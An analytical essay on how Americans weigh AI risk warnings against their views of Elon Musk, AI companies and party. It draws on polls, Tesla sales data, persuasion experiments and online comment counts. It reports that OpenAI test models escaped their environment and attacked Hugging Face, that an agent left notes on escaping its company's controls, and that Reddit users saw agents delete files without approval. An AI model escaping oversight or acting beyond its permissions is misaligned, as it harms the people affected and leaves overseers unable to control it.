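Elon Musk is far better known than Dario Amodei, whom half of Americans can't identify. Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only 2% of US adults were unfamiliar with Musk, while 47% viewed him unfavourably and 34% favourably. In January, a Pew Research Center (2026) survey with no neutral option found 58% unfavourable and 38% favourable. Musk warns that AI could end civilisation, and one of his companies makes the chatbot Grok. If opinions of a person can affect views of a technology or of warnings about it, the effect should be easiest to see with him.

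Americans' views of Musk have become divided by party. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. The share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75% over the same period. During those years, Musk bought Twitter, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates and ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Opinion of him therefore changed for reasons that had little to do with cars or AI.

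### Accepting the warning but not the man

Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open-ended questions about AI, then transcribed their spoken answers and sorted them into categories. One question, printed in the firm's *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), quoted Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and its danger "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads", and ended with "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

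According to Slingshot, many respondents took Musk's warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority did trust him, saying that his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most to manage the risk.

The question was about trust in Musk, so people gave their view of the warning only if they chose to. Their answers show that someone can believe a warning from a man they don't trust, but not how common this is. Nobody heard the warning without Musk's name, so the study can't show whether his name made it more or less convincing.

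Slingshot Strategies quotes a 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey on Musk's ownership of Grok. She called him "hugely intelligent" but thought his intelligence was "outweighed by his avarice and hubris", which suggests she thought highly of his expertise but not of his trustworthiness. Someone with that view has some reason to take his warning seriously but little reason to want him in charge.

Slingshot Strategies concluded that people judged Grok mainly by their existing opinion of Musk. But the question, "What do you think about Elon Musk owning Grok?", prompted people to talk about Musk, and they could answer it without ever having used Grok. Slingshot classed 15% of the answers as strongly negative. A few weeks later, 35% of adults told Verasight that they viewed Musk very unfavourably. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but many people who strongly dislike Musk seem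 not to have objected as strongly to his owning a chatbot.

People reacted more strongly to what Grok had produced. Slingshot told respondents that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. Outrage and disgust were the most common response, at 34%, while 13% hadn't heard about the incident. Groups that usually disagree reacted similarly, and many respondents blamed Musk personally. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found similar agreement in January on a question that didn't mention Musk or Grok: 95% of Democrats and 94% of Republicans said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children.

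### Far apart on Musk, close together on AI

The YouGov survey, of 1,133 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, also asked about Musk himself and about AI's effects on society:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of Musk | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| Unfavourable view of Musk | 87% | 55% | 21% |
| AI's effects will be positive | 29% | 17% | 33% |
| AI's effects will be negative | 48% | 54% | 45% |

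YouGov broke the answers down by party but not by opinion of Musk, so the table can't show whether people who like him are more hopeful about AI than people who don't. It does put a rough limit on the size of any effect. Suppose that liking Musk makes a person more likely to be hopeful about AI by some amount *b*, and that the parties have no other reason to differ about AI. Then:

party gap on AI = *b* × party gap on Musk

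Republicans were 59 points more likely than Democrats to view Musk favourably but only 4 points more likely to expect good from AI, so *b* would be 4/59, or about 7 points. Because the party samples are small, the true gap on AI could be as wide as 13 points, which would make *b* about 22 points. *b* could be larger than that only if something else made Democrats more hopeful about AI than Republicans and so hid the effect. Independents don't fit a simple pattern, because their opinion of Musk falls between the parties' but they are the least hopeful about AI.

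In YouGov's polling, men were more likely than women to view Musk favourably (41% to 26%) and to expect AI to be good for society (32% to 22%). If YouGov had compared Musk's admirers with his critics, the admirers would probably have been more hopeful about AI, partly because a larger share of them are men. That difference alone would not prove that Musk makes people more hopeful about AI.

Americans were wary of brain implants, the technology Musk's company Neuralink works on, before most Democrats turned against him. In a Pew survey of 10,260 adults, 78% opposed brain chips for improving their own thinking (Fortune, 2022). Pew conducted the survey in autumn 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Computer chips in human brains*), more than two years before Musk announced Neuralink's first human implant. Dislike of Musk therefore can't account for much of that opposition. Control over the chips seems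 to have mattered more, since 59% found them more acceptable if people could switch off the effects.

### Man, technology or party

If a pollster found that people who dislike Musk also dislike AI, there would be three obvious explanations. People's dislike of Musk may worsen their view of AI, as it might for someone who first hears about chatbots through Grok and wants nothing to do with them. Their dislike of AI may worsen their view of Musk, as Grok's sexualised images seem to have done for some of Slingshot's respondents. Or party affiliation may explain both, if Democrats pick up hostile views of Musk and AI from the same politicians and news outlets.

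Trends over time don't show whether views of Musk affect views of AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked American opinion daily and found that Republican support for developing AI rose and overtook Democratic support around the time of the 2024 election. The paper suggests that Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats. It also suggests that people may see more to gain from new technology when their own party is about to take power, or that Republicans may have liked AI's commercial turn. By May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told a Harris poll that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year (Axios, 2026). Musk joined the Republican campaign just as power was about to change hands, so the timing of the 2024 shift fits both the explanation based on Musk and the one based on the change of power.

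### What Tesla buyers did

The evidence about Musk's cars is better, because every new car has to be registered. Gillingham and colleagues compared monthly registrations in more and less Democratic counties from March 2020 to April 2025. They treated October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, as the turning point.

Before then, Democratic areas had been moving towards Teslas. The researchers estimated that monthly registrations in a hypothetical all-Democratic county were rising, relative to those in an all-Republican one, by 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles each month. Afterwards they fell by 0.05 each month on the same measure, a change of about 0.2. The trend for other electric and hybrid cars shifted by almost exactly as much in the opposite direction, which suggests that nearly every lost Tesla buyer bought one of those cars instead.

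If the earlier trend had continued, Tesla would have sold about a million more cars by April 2025. A second method, which compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, gives an estimate of 1.26 million lost sales. Both estimates assume that Musk's politics neither attracted nor repelled Republican buyers.

Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in the United States over those two and a half years, so even the lower estimate implies that it would otherwise have sold about a million a year, compared with around 671,000 in 2023, its best year. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many cars. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because an ageing range of cars or stronger competition would explain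 the pattern only if it put off Democrats more than Republicans.

Unlike a poll, a purchase shows whether a feeling is strong enough to affect how someone spends tens of thousands of dollars, but it doesn't show what the buyer believes. A Democrat may avoid Teslas because she now thinks they are bad cars, because she doesn't want to make Musk richer, or because of what her neighbours would say. Only in the first case has her dislike of Musk changed her judgment of the technology. Most of the lost buyers chose another electric or hybrid car, so they probably objected to Musk.

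There is some survey evidence that the dislike spread beyond Tesla to other electric cars. For *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles*, Flores, Burgess and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what they intended to buy. According to CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025), liberals became less willing to buy a Tesla between May 2024 and March 2025 and then began to lose interest in electric cars in general, while conservatives stayed uninterested throughout. Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, wondered whether liberals were rejecting electric cars or had ruled out Tesla, the leading brand with a superior charging network, and found the alternatives less appealing.

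The study also found that liberals who liked Musk wanted an electric car about as much as a year earlier, while those who disliked him had become far less willing to buy one from any brand, according to Jalopnik's *Liberal Americans Cool On All EVs, Not Just Teslas*. Political outlook alone can't explain a difference between two groups of liberals, although the few who like Musk are probably unusual in other ways. These results may not conflict with the sales figures, which count hybrids together with other electric cars. Some former Tesla customers may have gone back to a car with a petrol engine.

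If people treat chatbots as they treat cars, Grok will lose some users who dislike Musk, but most of them will switch to ChatGPT or Claude rather than give up on AI. People should find it even easier to separate their view of AI risk warnings from their view of Musk, because they can hear the same warnings from Geoffrey Hinton.

Musk may also influence people who pay no attention to him, through his ownership of Twitter. Serlin and Yorgason (2026) used repeated surveys of more than 8,000 people to study how political views changed after he bought the site. People who had used it before the purchase moved to the right on economic and social issues, but not on climate, where Musk is less conservative. Strong Democrats left the site, which limited his influence over them.

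### The same warning under different names

To find out whether Musk's name affects how people receive a warning, researchers would have to vary only the name. They could first ask people about their party and their views of Musk and AI. Then they could show everyone the same warning, credited at random to Musk, to Hinton or to nobody, and ask how dangerous they think AI is. Because the versions are assigned at random, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. If Musk's critics believe the warning less with his name on it than with no name, their dislike of him is affecting their view of the danger.

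Party is harder to separate from opinion of Musk. The researchers would need to compare people of the same party who disagree about him, but only 8% of Democrats view him favourably. Even without that comparison, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two versions among Democrats would take about 1,600 Democrats per version, more people than many polls interview in total. To test whether opinion of AI affects opinion of Musk, they would have to reverse the experiment by randomly giving people good or bad news about AI and then asking about Musk.

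Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on Musk's AI warnings. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), an argument based on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, the opposite of what each group's opinion of Musk would suggest. But the argument also cited Altman and Amodei, and liberals may have been more inclined to worry about AI regardless of who gave the warnings.

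*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) tested, on subjects other than AI, whether a speaker's view on one issue affects how well he persuades people on another. It involved about 6,500 US adults in all. In the main experiment, participants read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade treaty, either alone or together with the speaker's view on abortion.

The trade argument was much less persuasive when readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion. Support for the treaty was 13 points lower after the favourable argument, and 20 points higher after the unfavourable one, than when the same argument appeared alone. Agreeing with him about abortion made almost no difference. The effect persisted when Bonomi described the speaker as non-partisan, but disappeared in a follow-up where the two statements came from different speakers, so it depended on the speaker's own view of abortion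 rather than the mention of the topic. Musk's politics seem to have affected car buyers similarly, putting off liberals without attracting conservatives.

Bonomi uses this lopsided result to ask whether the readers were reasoning sensibly. They might have treated the speaker's view on abortion as a clue to how far they could trust him on trade. In that case:

trust when his view is unknown = *λ* × trust if he agrees + (1 − *λ*) × trust if he disagrees

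*λ* is the reader's guess at the chance that the speaker agrees with them. If discovering a disagreement lowers trust, discovering an agreement must raise it, because the reader's initial trust is an average of the trust they would have in each case. If *λ* is one half, a loss of 13 points should come with a gain of 13. The gain was about 2 points, which could be chance. Bonomi concludes that many readers were probably distancing themselves from someone they saw as being on the other side.

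That conclusion depends on *λ*, the share of strangers who readers assume hold the same views as they do. The expected gain is the loss multiplied by (1 − *λ*)/*λ*. If *λ* is four in five, a 13-point loss implies a gain of only about 3 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Some readers may therefore have been more reasonable than the result suggests.

### When to judge a claim by its speaker

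Some of Bonomi's readers took the speaker's recommendation as a reason to oppose the treaty. Support for the treaty was 11 points lower among those who disagreed with him about abortion and had read his argument for it than among people who had read nothing. This reaction makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to recommend a treaty that is bad for the reader than one that is good, which could be true if he wants an economy the reader would hate.

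Extinction would kill Musk's supporters and opponents alike, so it is hard to see how the same reasoning could apply to it. A Democrat who dislikes his politics has good reason to distrust his proposals for who should build AI and under what rules, because those could favour his companies or allies. She has much less reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, and even a warning meant as marketing would not be evidence that AI is safe.

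A speaker's character matters most when he gives no argument. Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear warheads is a bare assertion, so listeners have little to judge it by except his knowledge and honesty. If he gave reasons, people could judge them on their merits, regardless of who gave them. Few people can check technical claims about future AI systems, though, so they are right to rely partly on who is speaking. They don't have to rely on Musk, but if they ignore him, they still have to decide how much to trust Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement and don't run AI companies.

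Several of Slingshot's respondents noticed that Musk builds the technology he warns about. Slingshot asked whether he should manage the risk, and his reasons for building AI matter a great deal to that question, even though they don't affect how dangerous AI is. People who accepted his warning but didn't trust him to manage the risk were being consistent. Those who did trust him cited his intelligence, which is relevant to whether he understands the danger but not to whether he would put other people's safety ahead of his company.

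## Readers' comments after the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Musk and others had warned about AI for years, mostly with forecasts, and the incident gave people an actual event to react to.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face announced an autonomous cyberattack on 16 July, and that OpenAI said days later that its own models were responsible. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then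 signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development.

*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes how the story returned in the last days of August, after OpenAI gave outside researchers access to information about the attack. That weekend the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay that told the story of the agents as the rise and fall of three "civilizations". The essay went viral, and critics accused Patel of taking fanciful liberties, according to *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026).

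### What New York Times readers wrote

Between those two waves of news, *The New York Times* ran a guest essay by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. In August a member of an online forum had Anthropic's model Claude Fable sort the readers' comments by theme. The model considered only comments with at least two upvotes, gave each one a single theme, and added up the votes. There were 199 such comments, with 4,372 upvotes between them. These were the eleven themes with the most votes:

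| What the comments argued | Comments | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Greed will keep the AI race going whatever the warnings | 8 | 547 |
| Soares is right, and governments should slow or pause AI | 12 | 456 |
| AI behaves badly because it learned from people | 7 | 358 |
| Political leaders are ignorant, complicit or asleep | 7 | 323 |
| AI enriches tech oligarchs at everyone else's expense | 14 | 284 |
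| The intrusions are crimes and deserve fines or prison | 9 | 279 |
| Reckless private labs are building weapons without oversight | 3 | 263 |
| Loss of control may be near | 11 | 246 |
| AI is not an agent and wants nothing | 16 | 200 |
| The damage is already here, in scams and worse services | 8 | 159 |
| The alarm is itself a product, meant to sell AI | 8 | 152 |

In two of these themes, commenters dismissed the warning, or at least the way people usually put it, by saying that AI is not an agent or that the alarm is a product. These themes account for 24 comments (12%) and 352 upvotes (8%). Only 4 more comments, with 13 upvotes, said outright that the threat was overblown. The five themes in which commenters blamed greed, politicians, oligarchs or reckless labs, or demanded punishment, received 1,696 upvotes (39%).

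Those five themes drew almost five times as many votes as the dismissive ones, but they contain less than twice as many comments, 41 in total. The claim that AI is not an agent appeared in more comments than any other theme. The people who made it averaged 12.5 upvotes each, while the three who wrote about reckless labs averaged 88.

Upvotes are useful because they include some of the readers who didn't comment. But one reader can vote for many comments, so the 4,372 votes may come from far fewer people. Comments posted early also have more time to collect votes, so a few early, well-written ones about greed could account for much of the 39%.

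The same person had run a similar analysis in July of comments on the newspaper's coverage of the incident itself. Existential alarm was the theme with the most upvotes, although the article was not explicitly about extinction.

### Distrust without dismissal

These readers plainly disliked AI companies, but few of them took that as a reason to worry less about AI. Comments about greed, oligarchs, punishment and reckless labs received 1,373 upvotes, about nine times the 152 for comments that called the alarm a sales pitch. There were 34 comments in the first group and 8 in the second, a ratio of about four to one. These figures exclude the theme about political leaders because it is mainly a complaint about government.

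Some of the 34 may not have believed in a catastrophe. Someone who says that AI enriches oligarchs may be thinking about wages. The other three themes are harder to read that way. People who complain that greed will defeat every warning probably think the warnings have some merit, and those who demand prison for an intrusion probably don't think a company made it up.

The people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement had hardly mentioned the companies, but they were judging a sentence that came with no names, while the 2026 readers were responding to news of a break-in.

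Even the 24 dismissive comments may include some from worried people. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also called the company "completely reckless" for running its models with weak safeguards and poor monitoring. Under a rule of one theme per comment, Hutchins could have been counted either with those who see a sales pitch or with those who blame reckless labs.

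The argument about agency is similar. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote on X that Patel's essay was dangerously misleading because of the language it used about the agents. In the same post, he said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed to improve massively (Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). People can want harmful behavior stopped even if the agents have no intentions.

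Whether AI has intentions matters more for deciding whom to blame, and Luccioni and LaCroix objected to talk of "rogue" agents for this reason. A reader who insists that humans configured everything may therefore be asking for more regulation of OpenAI.

### Limits of the count

The person who ran the analysis described the newspaper's readers as left-leaning, which may explain some of the hostility to oligarchs and politicians. People who choose to read an essay by Soares are probably more open to his argument than the newspaper's other readers. Nobody reported checking the model's sorting by hand.

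An AI model can make many errors in this kind of task. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a different model to sort Reddit posts about AI, and 89% of its labels were correct in a sample they checked. The same error rate here would misplace about 22 of the 199 comments, nearly as many as the dismissive themes contain. Their two human checkers agreed with each other on only 72% of the posts, so the right label is often not obvious.

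The vote shares also depend on how comments are sorted into themes. Some people played down the incident by arguing that AI copies human behaviour, suggesting that a model trained on stories about hackers had merely acted one out. If all 358 votes for that theme counted as dismissal, the dismissive share of votes would double to 16%, still well below 39%.

The two-vote minimum could hide more. Readers who liked Soares's essay would not have upvoted many comments that mocked it, so some mockery probably fell below the cut. But for dismissive comments to make up half of the total, the analysis would have to have left out at least 151 of them and nothing else:

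(24 + 151) / (199 + 151) = 50%

The sample may understate suspicion of the companies' motives. In a September poll by Public First, 26% of Americans said AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing, but only 4% of the comments fell under that theme. Some of the difference must come from the method, because the pollster offered marketing as an answer and the commenters had to think of it themselves.

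### Is dismissal more common elsewhere?

One reader of the analysis was surprised by the result, because the two dismissive arguments were the most common ones they had encountered on YouTube, Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and among colleagues. The reader added that some filtering might be skewing the impression. Another reader suggested that people in the technology world, who tend to favour open-source software and to be wary of Luddites, were already inclined to distrust anything from the big AI companies.

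Readers can see an argument constantly even when only a minority of commenters make it. If dismissive comments were no more common on those sites than in *The New York Times*, at 12%, and appeared in random order, a person who read 20 comments under a story would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.88²⁰). After a month of reading about the incident, this person could honestly report seeing the argument under almost every story.

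Replies on Bluesky offer some support for the surprised reader, though. Newton posted there in July about reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls, and the hostile replies surprised him. His Platformer column about them, *A big week for AI denialism*, sorts the arguments into three groups. One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Another said that software has no intent beyond its prompt, and a third said that the model had simply learned from hacker stories and science fiction.

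Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found the marketing theory ridiculous. OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had attacked one of its partners, and the company had taken several days to notice. He granted that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the gain could outweigh the risk. On the training data, he replied that people should worry more, not less, if an AI acts out the science fiction it was trained on.

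Newton is right that none of the three arguments makes the break-in less serious for the company. But he chose which replies to quote and did not count them.

The marketing theory was common enough on X to annoy people. Weiß (2026), in the German blog post *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes one user who complained that some people will believe anything "as long as the story sounds cynical and jaded enough". Astral Codex Ten argued more convincingly against the theory, saying that a company would hardly invent a story that forced it to pause training, as Sam Altman said OpenAI had done after the incident. Astral Codex Ten promised to retract this argument if OpenAI turned out to have needed to rearrange its computer chips anyway.

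Hacker News looks less dismissive than the surprised reader remembered, at least in the first hours. mfiguiere (2026) submitted OpenAI's announcement to the site on 21 July, and many of the early replies were alarmed or darkly amused. One commenter was hardening their home computers and doubted that it would be enough. Another congratulated the model ("Good bot") on cheating so resourcefully. Several argued over whether OpenAI had been careless. One suspected that its staff were "exaggerating a bit", but said this was not an accusation of marketing. These are early replies from one day, when most of the commenters were still working out what had happened, so they can't show what is typical of the site.

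On LinkedIn, security professionals read the announcement as public relations. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that "the PR spin is a little too clean", since the announcement made both companies look good. She was criticising the presentation, not denying the attack. Astral Codex Ten similarly noted that Hugging Face used the incident to promote the freely available AI models its business depends on.

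### What researchers have counted on Reddit

Reddit is the only site on the surprised reader's list that researchers have studied on a large scale. But they have mostly counted other things, and the largest studies end before July 2026.

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators, five to a post, judged whether each of 2,690 posts expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers tested several AI models against these judgments and used one of the best to label the full collection. It labeled 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust and 41% as expressing neither.

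This is trust in the tools, and most of it came from using them. About 88% of the distrustful posts complained that AI was unreliable, and about 16% suggested that it had harmful intentions. The models were much better at detecting complaints about performance than moral ones, so the 16% figure is uncertain. Posters who cited the companies behind AI as their reason for trust or distrust were more often distrustful.

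Such distrust could well lead people to dismiss warnings about AI risk. Someone who has struggled to make ChatGPT follow a simple instruction may laugh at the idea that it could take over the world, as the Siri user did in 2023. The study does not show how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about mixed feelings. The model labelled only 1% of posts "both", but in tests it had found just 15% of the posts that human annotators put in that category.

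Another analysis was closer to the subject of AI risk. Its author searched Reddit for 40 terms, such as "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", and gathered 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026. After removing off-topic communities, the author used software to group the remaining 6,374 posts by meaning, then reviewed the groups by hand and found 23 that made sense. Their subjects ranged from regulation to AI consciousness, and the largest group held only about 10% of the posts.

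The angriest or gloomiest groups were about problems people already faced: lost jobs, floods of AI-generated content, AI misuse in schools, and broken trust in particular AI companies. None was about extinction in the abstract. But the software scored tone rather than belief, so it can rate a calm explanation of why everyone may die as neutral and a furious post about a chatbot update as very negative.

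*AI as a threat?* (2025) examined discussions of AI at work in 72 occupational Reddit forums, from actuaries to firefighters, between 2009 and 2024. Many people worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly used AI and praised its effect on their productivity. People in occupations that rely heavily on mathematics and problem-solving worried less about displacement. In teaching and sales, people talked more about how to apply AI. The release of ChatGPT changed the discussions, judging by an estimate of how they would have gone without it.

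The pattern matches surveys in which people use chatbots and still expect them to do harm. It also makes it doubtful that one label can describe all of Reddit, since actuaries' and teachers' forums can react differently to the same news.

The newest and largest study is by Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used an AI model that flagged about 575,000 as describing harm from AI. In a manual check, 70% of the flagged posts did describe such harm, which would bring the number down to roughly 400,000. The model then built a list of harms from the posts instead of starting from experts' categories.

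Most of the list consisted of everyday problems. User frustration applied to 45% of the posts, false or inaccurate output to 16% and psychological distress to 14%, and a post could count under several headings. More than 70% described harm to the person writing. Some posts were about the concentration of power, but too few to have their own category. By contrast, comments about oligarchs and greed in *The New York Times* drew hundreds of votes.

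The difference probably comes more from what prompted people to write than from who they are. Someone might start a Reddit thread because a chatbot lost their work, and the same person might comment on a newspaper essay because it is about the fate of humanity.

Before the Hugging Face incident, some Reddit users had already experienced out-of-control AI on a small scale. Posts about agents taking actions nobody had approved rose steeply in early 2026. One person returned to their computer to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. A report of agents breaking into another company may have sounded less like science fiction or advertising to readers with such experiences.

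Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI also took up a steadily growing share of the posts, but this supports the surprised reader less than it first seems. Many came from employees whose managers had forced AI on them, and who were objecting to promises rather than warnings. "AI is incapable of doing our jobs at the moment," one wrote. A worker who has heard a year of inflated promises might well take a warning as more exaggeration, but Rowe and colleagues could not have measured that. They would not have counted a reply that dismissed extinction as hype, because they left out all comments and kept hypothetical discussions of harm only if the writer clearly expressed distress.

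The surprised reader may be right about Reddit, but these studies can't show it either way. To find out, someone would have to collect replies to the same news story from several sites, sort them into the same categories, and have people check the results.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

There is even less evidence for the other big platforms. Nobody seems to have published a count of how people on YouTube, TikTok or X respond to AI risk warnings, and the closest studies address related questions.

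*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compared the topics of online videos about AI with their views, likes and comments. Controversial subjects such as AI art and unregulated technology attracted many comments, and discussion of ethical and existential risks helped drive engagement. However, people can comment out of fear or to mock, so a large number of comments on a video about extinction doesn't show that its viewers were convinced.

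*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how news reports, research publications, Reddit and TikTok describe the use of language models in health. Mentions of risks such as misinformation grew steadily across all the sources, but they were no more common on TikTok and Reddit than in news reports and research publications, and sometimes less common. Mentions of risks to individuals declined on TikTok. The TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of a technical fault. Also, a video about asking a chatbot for medical advice is weak evidence of what its maker thinks about extinction warnings.

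On X, at least, view counts show the size of the silent audience. When Marcus reproduced Seth's post about the Patel essay, the post had 685,000 views, about 1,400 likes and 179 replies, or roughly one reply per 3,800 views.

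## Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about four months after joining from OpenAI. That evening he published seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

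In a later post, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", since many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

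Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying Coxon was correct and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that he also called the risk from present models low, which much of the coverage left out.

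Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that the company's more senior employees were generally more concerned, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

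The first post passed 110 million views within about a day. Politicians of both parties had responded by Wednesday afternoon, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the need to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Cruz later said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread, according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*.

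On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's thread with the essay on pacing AI that Amodei had published the day before. The blogger concluded that the two men agreed about the danger, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

### Four kinds of response

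Nobody seems to have classified by opinion the 19,600 replies the first post had received by 12 September, so the size of each camp is unknown. Posts, articles and comments from those days do show what the camps argued.

Some people were frightened. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology. No AI story had reached the chat before, but now an arts reporter asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Hopkins (2026) told his newsletter readers in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that they should be alarmed that nobody at Anthropic had denied it.

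Others were angry with the companies but didn't believe that AI would kill everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI agents built on language models can't become superintelligent by themselves, but he was appalled that employees of an American company would say they were building something that might kill everyone and then keep building it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport blames a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. He argues that the companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. The title overstates the case, because Hubinger had described a danger and hadn't threatened anyone.

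Many of Newport's readers shared his anger. One, who works in a creative field, wrote, "I don't remember humanity voting and asking for our species to be erased," and asked why nobody could unplug AI. Another felt powerless and wanted a movement like the parents' campaigns against smartphones. A third expected a disaster whatever anyone did. Two of the eleven readers who began a thread suspected the companies of stoking fear for their own benefit, one because regulation would keep out competitors. Another reader doubted this, saying the cost of building AI already kept most competitors out. Like the *New York Times* readers who commented on the Hugging Face incident, Newport's readers wrote more about recklessness than about marketing. However, his blog attracts people who are already wary of technology companies.

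The charge of fear marketing was louder on X. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) shows that the phrase "doom marketing" was already familiar in June, just after Anthropic filed to go public. By September the sale was weeks away and could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Bass (2026) claimed on X that the donors behind AI safety groups held so much Anthropic stock that "doom" had become part of a business model. Shared donors would be a reason to want other evaluators as well, but would not show whether Hubinger's estimate was too high.

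Coxon answered the charge by pointing out that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear made AI companies look more valuable. But he had also publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise its share price.

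A related suspicion was that Coxon was sincere but part of an organised campaign. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had believed in AI doom long before he joined either company, and that a network of like-minded people helped him choose his timing. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* presents it as odd that "this random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station in one night. In a forum post, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), SmokingJoe repeats a claim by the outlet Pirate Wires, based on unnamed sources, that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had denied working with outside organisations.

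Planning alone can't explain the attention Coxon's post received. He certainly planned the announcement, since he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, but campaigners, companies and politicians also plan announcements, and most of those get far less attention. Planning also can't explain why people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him at some risk to their careers.

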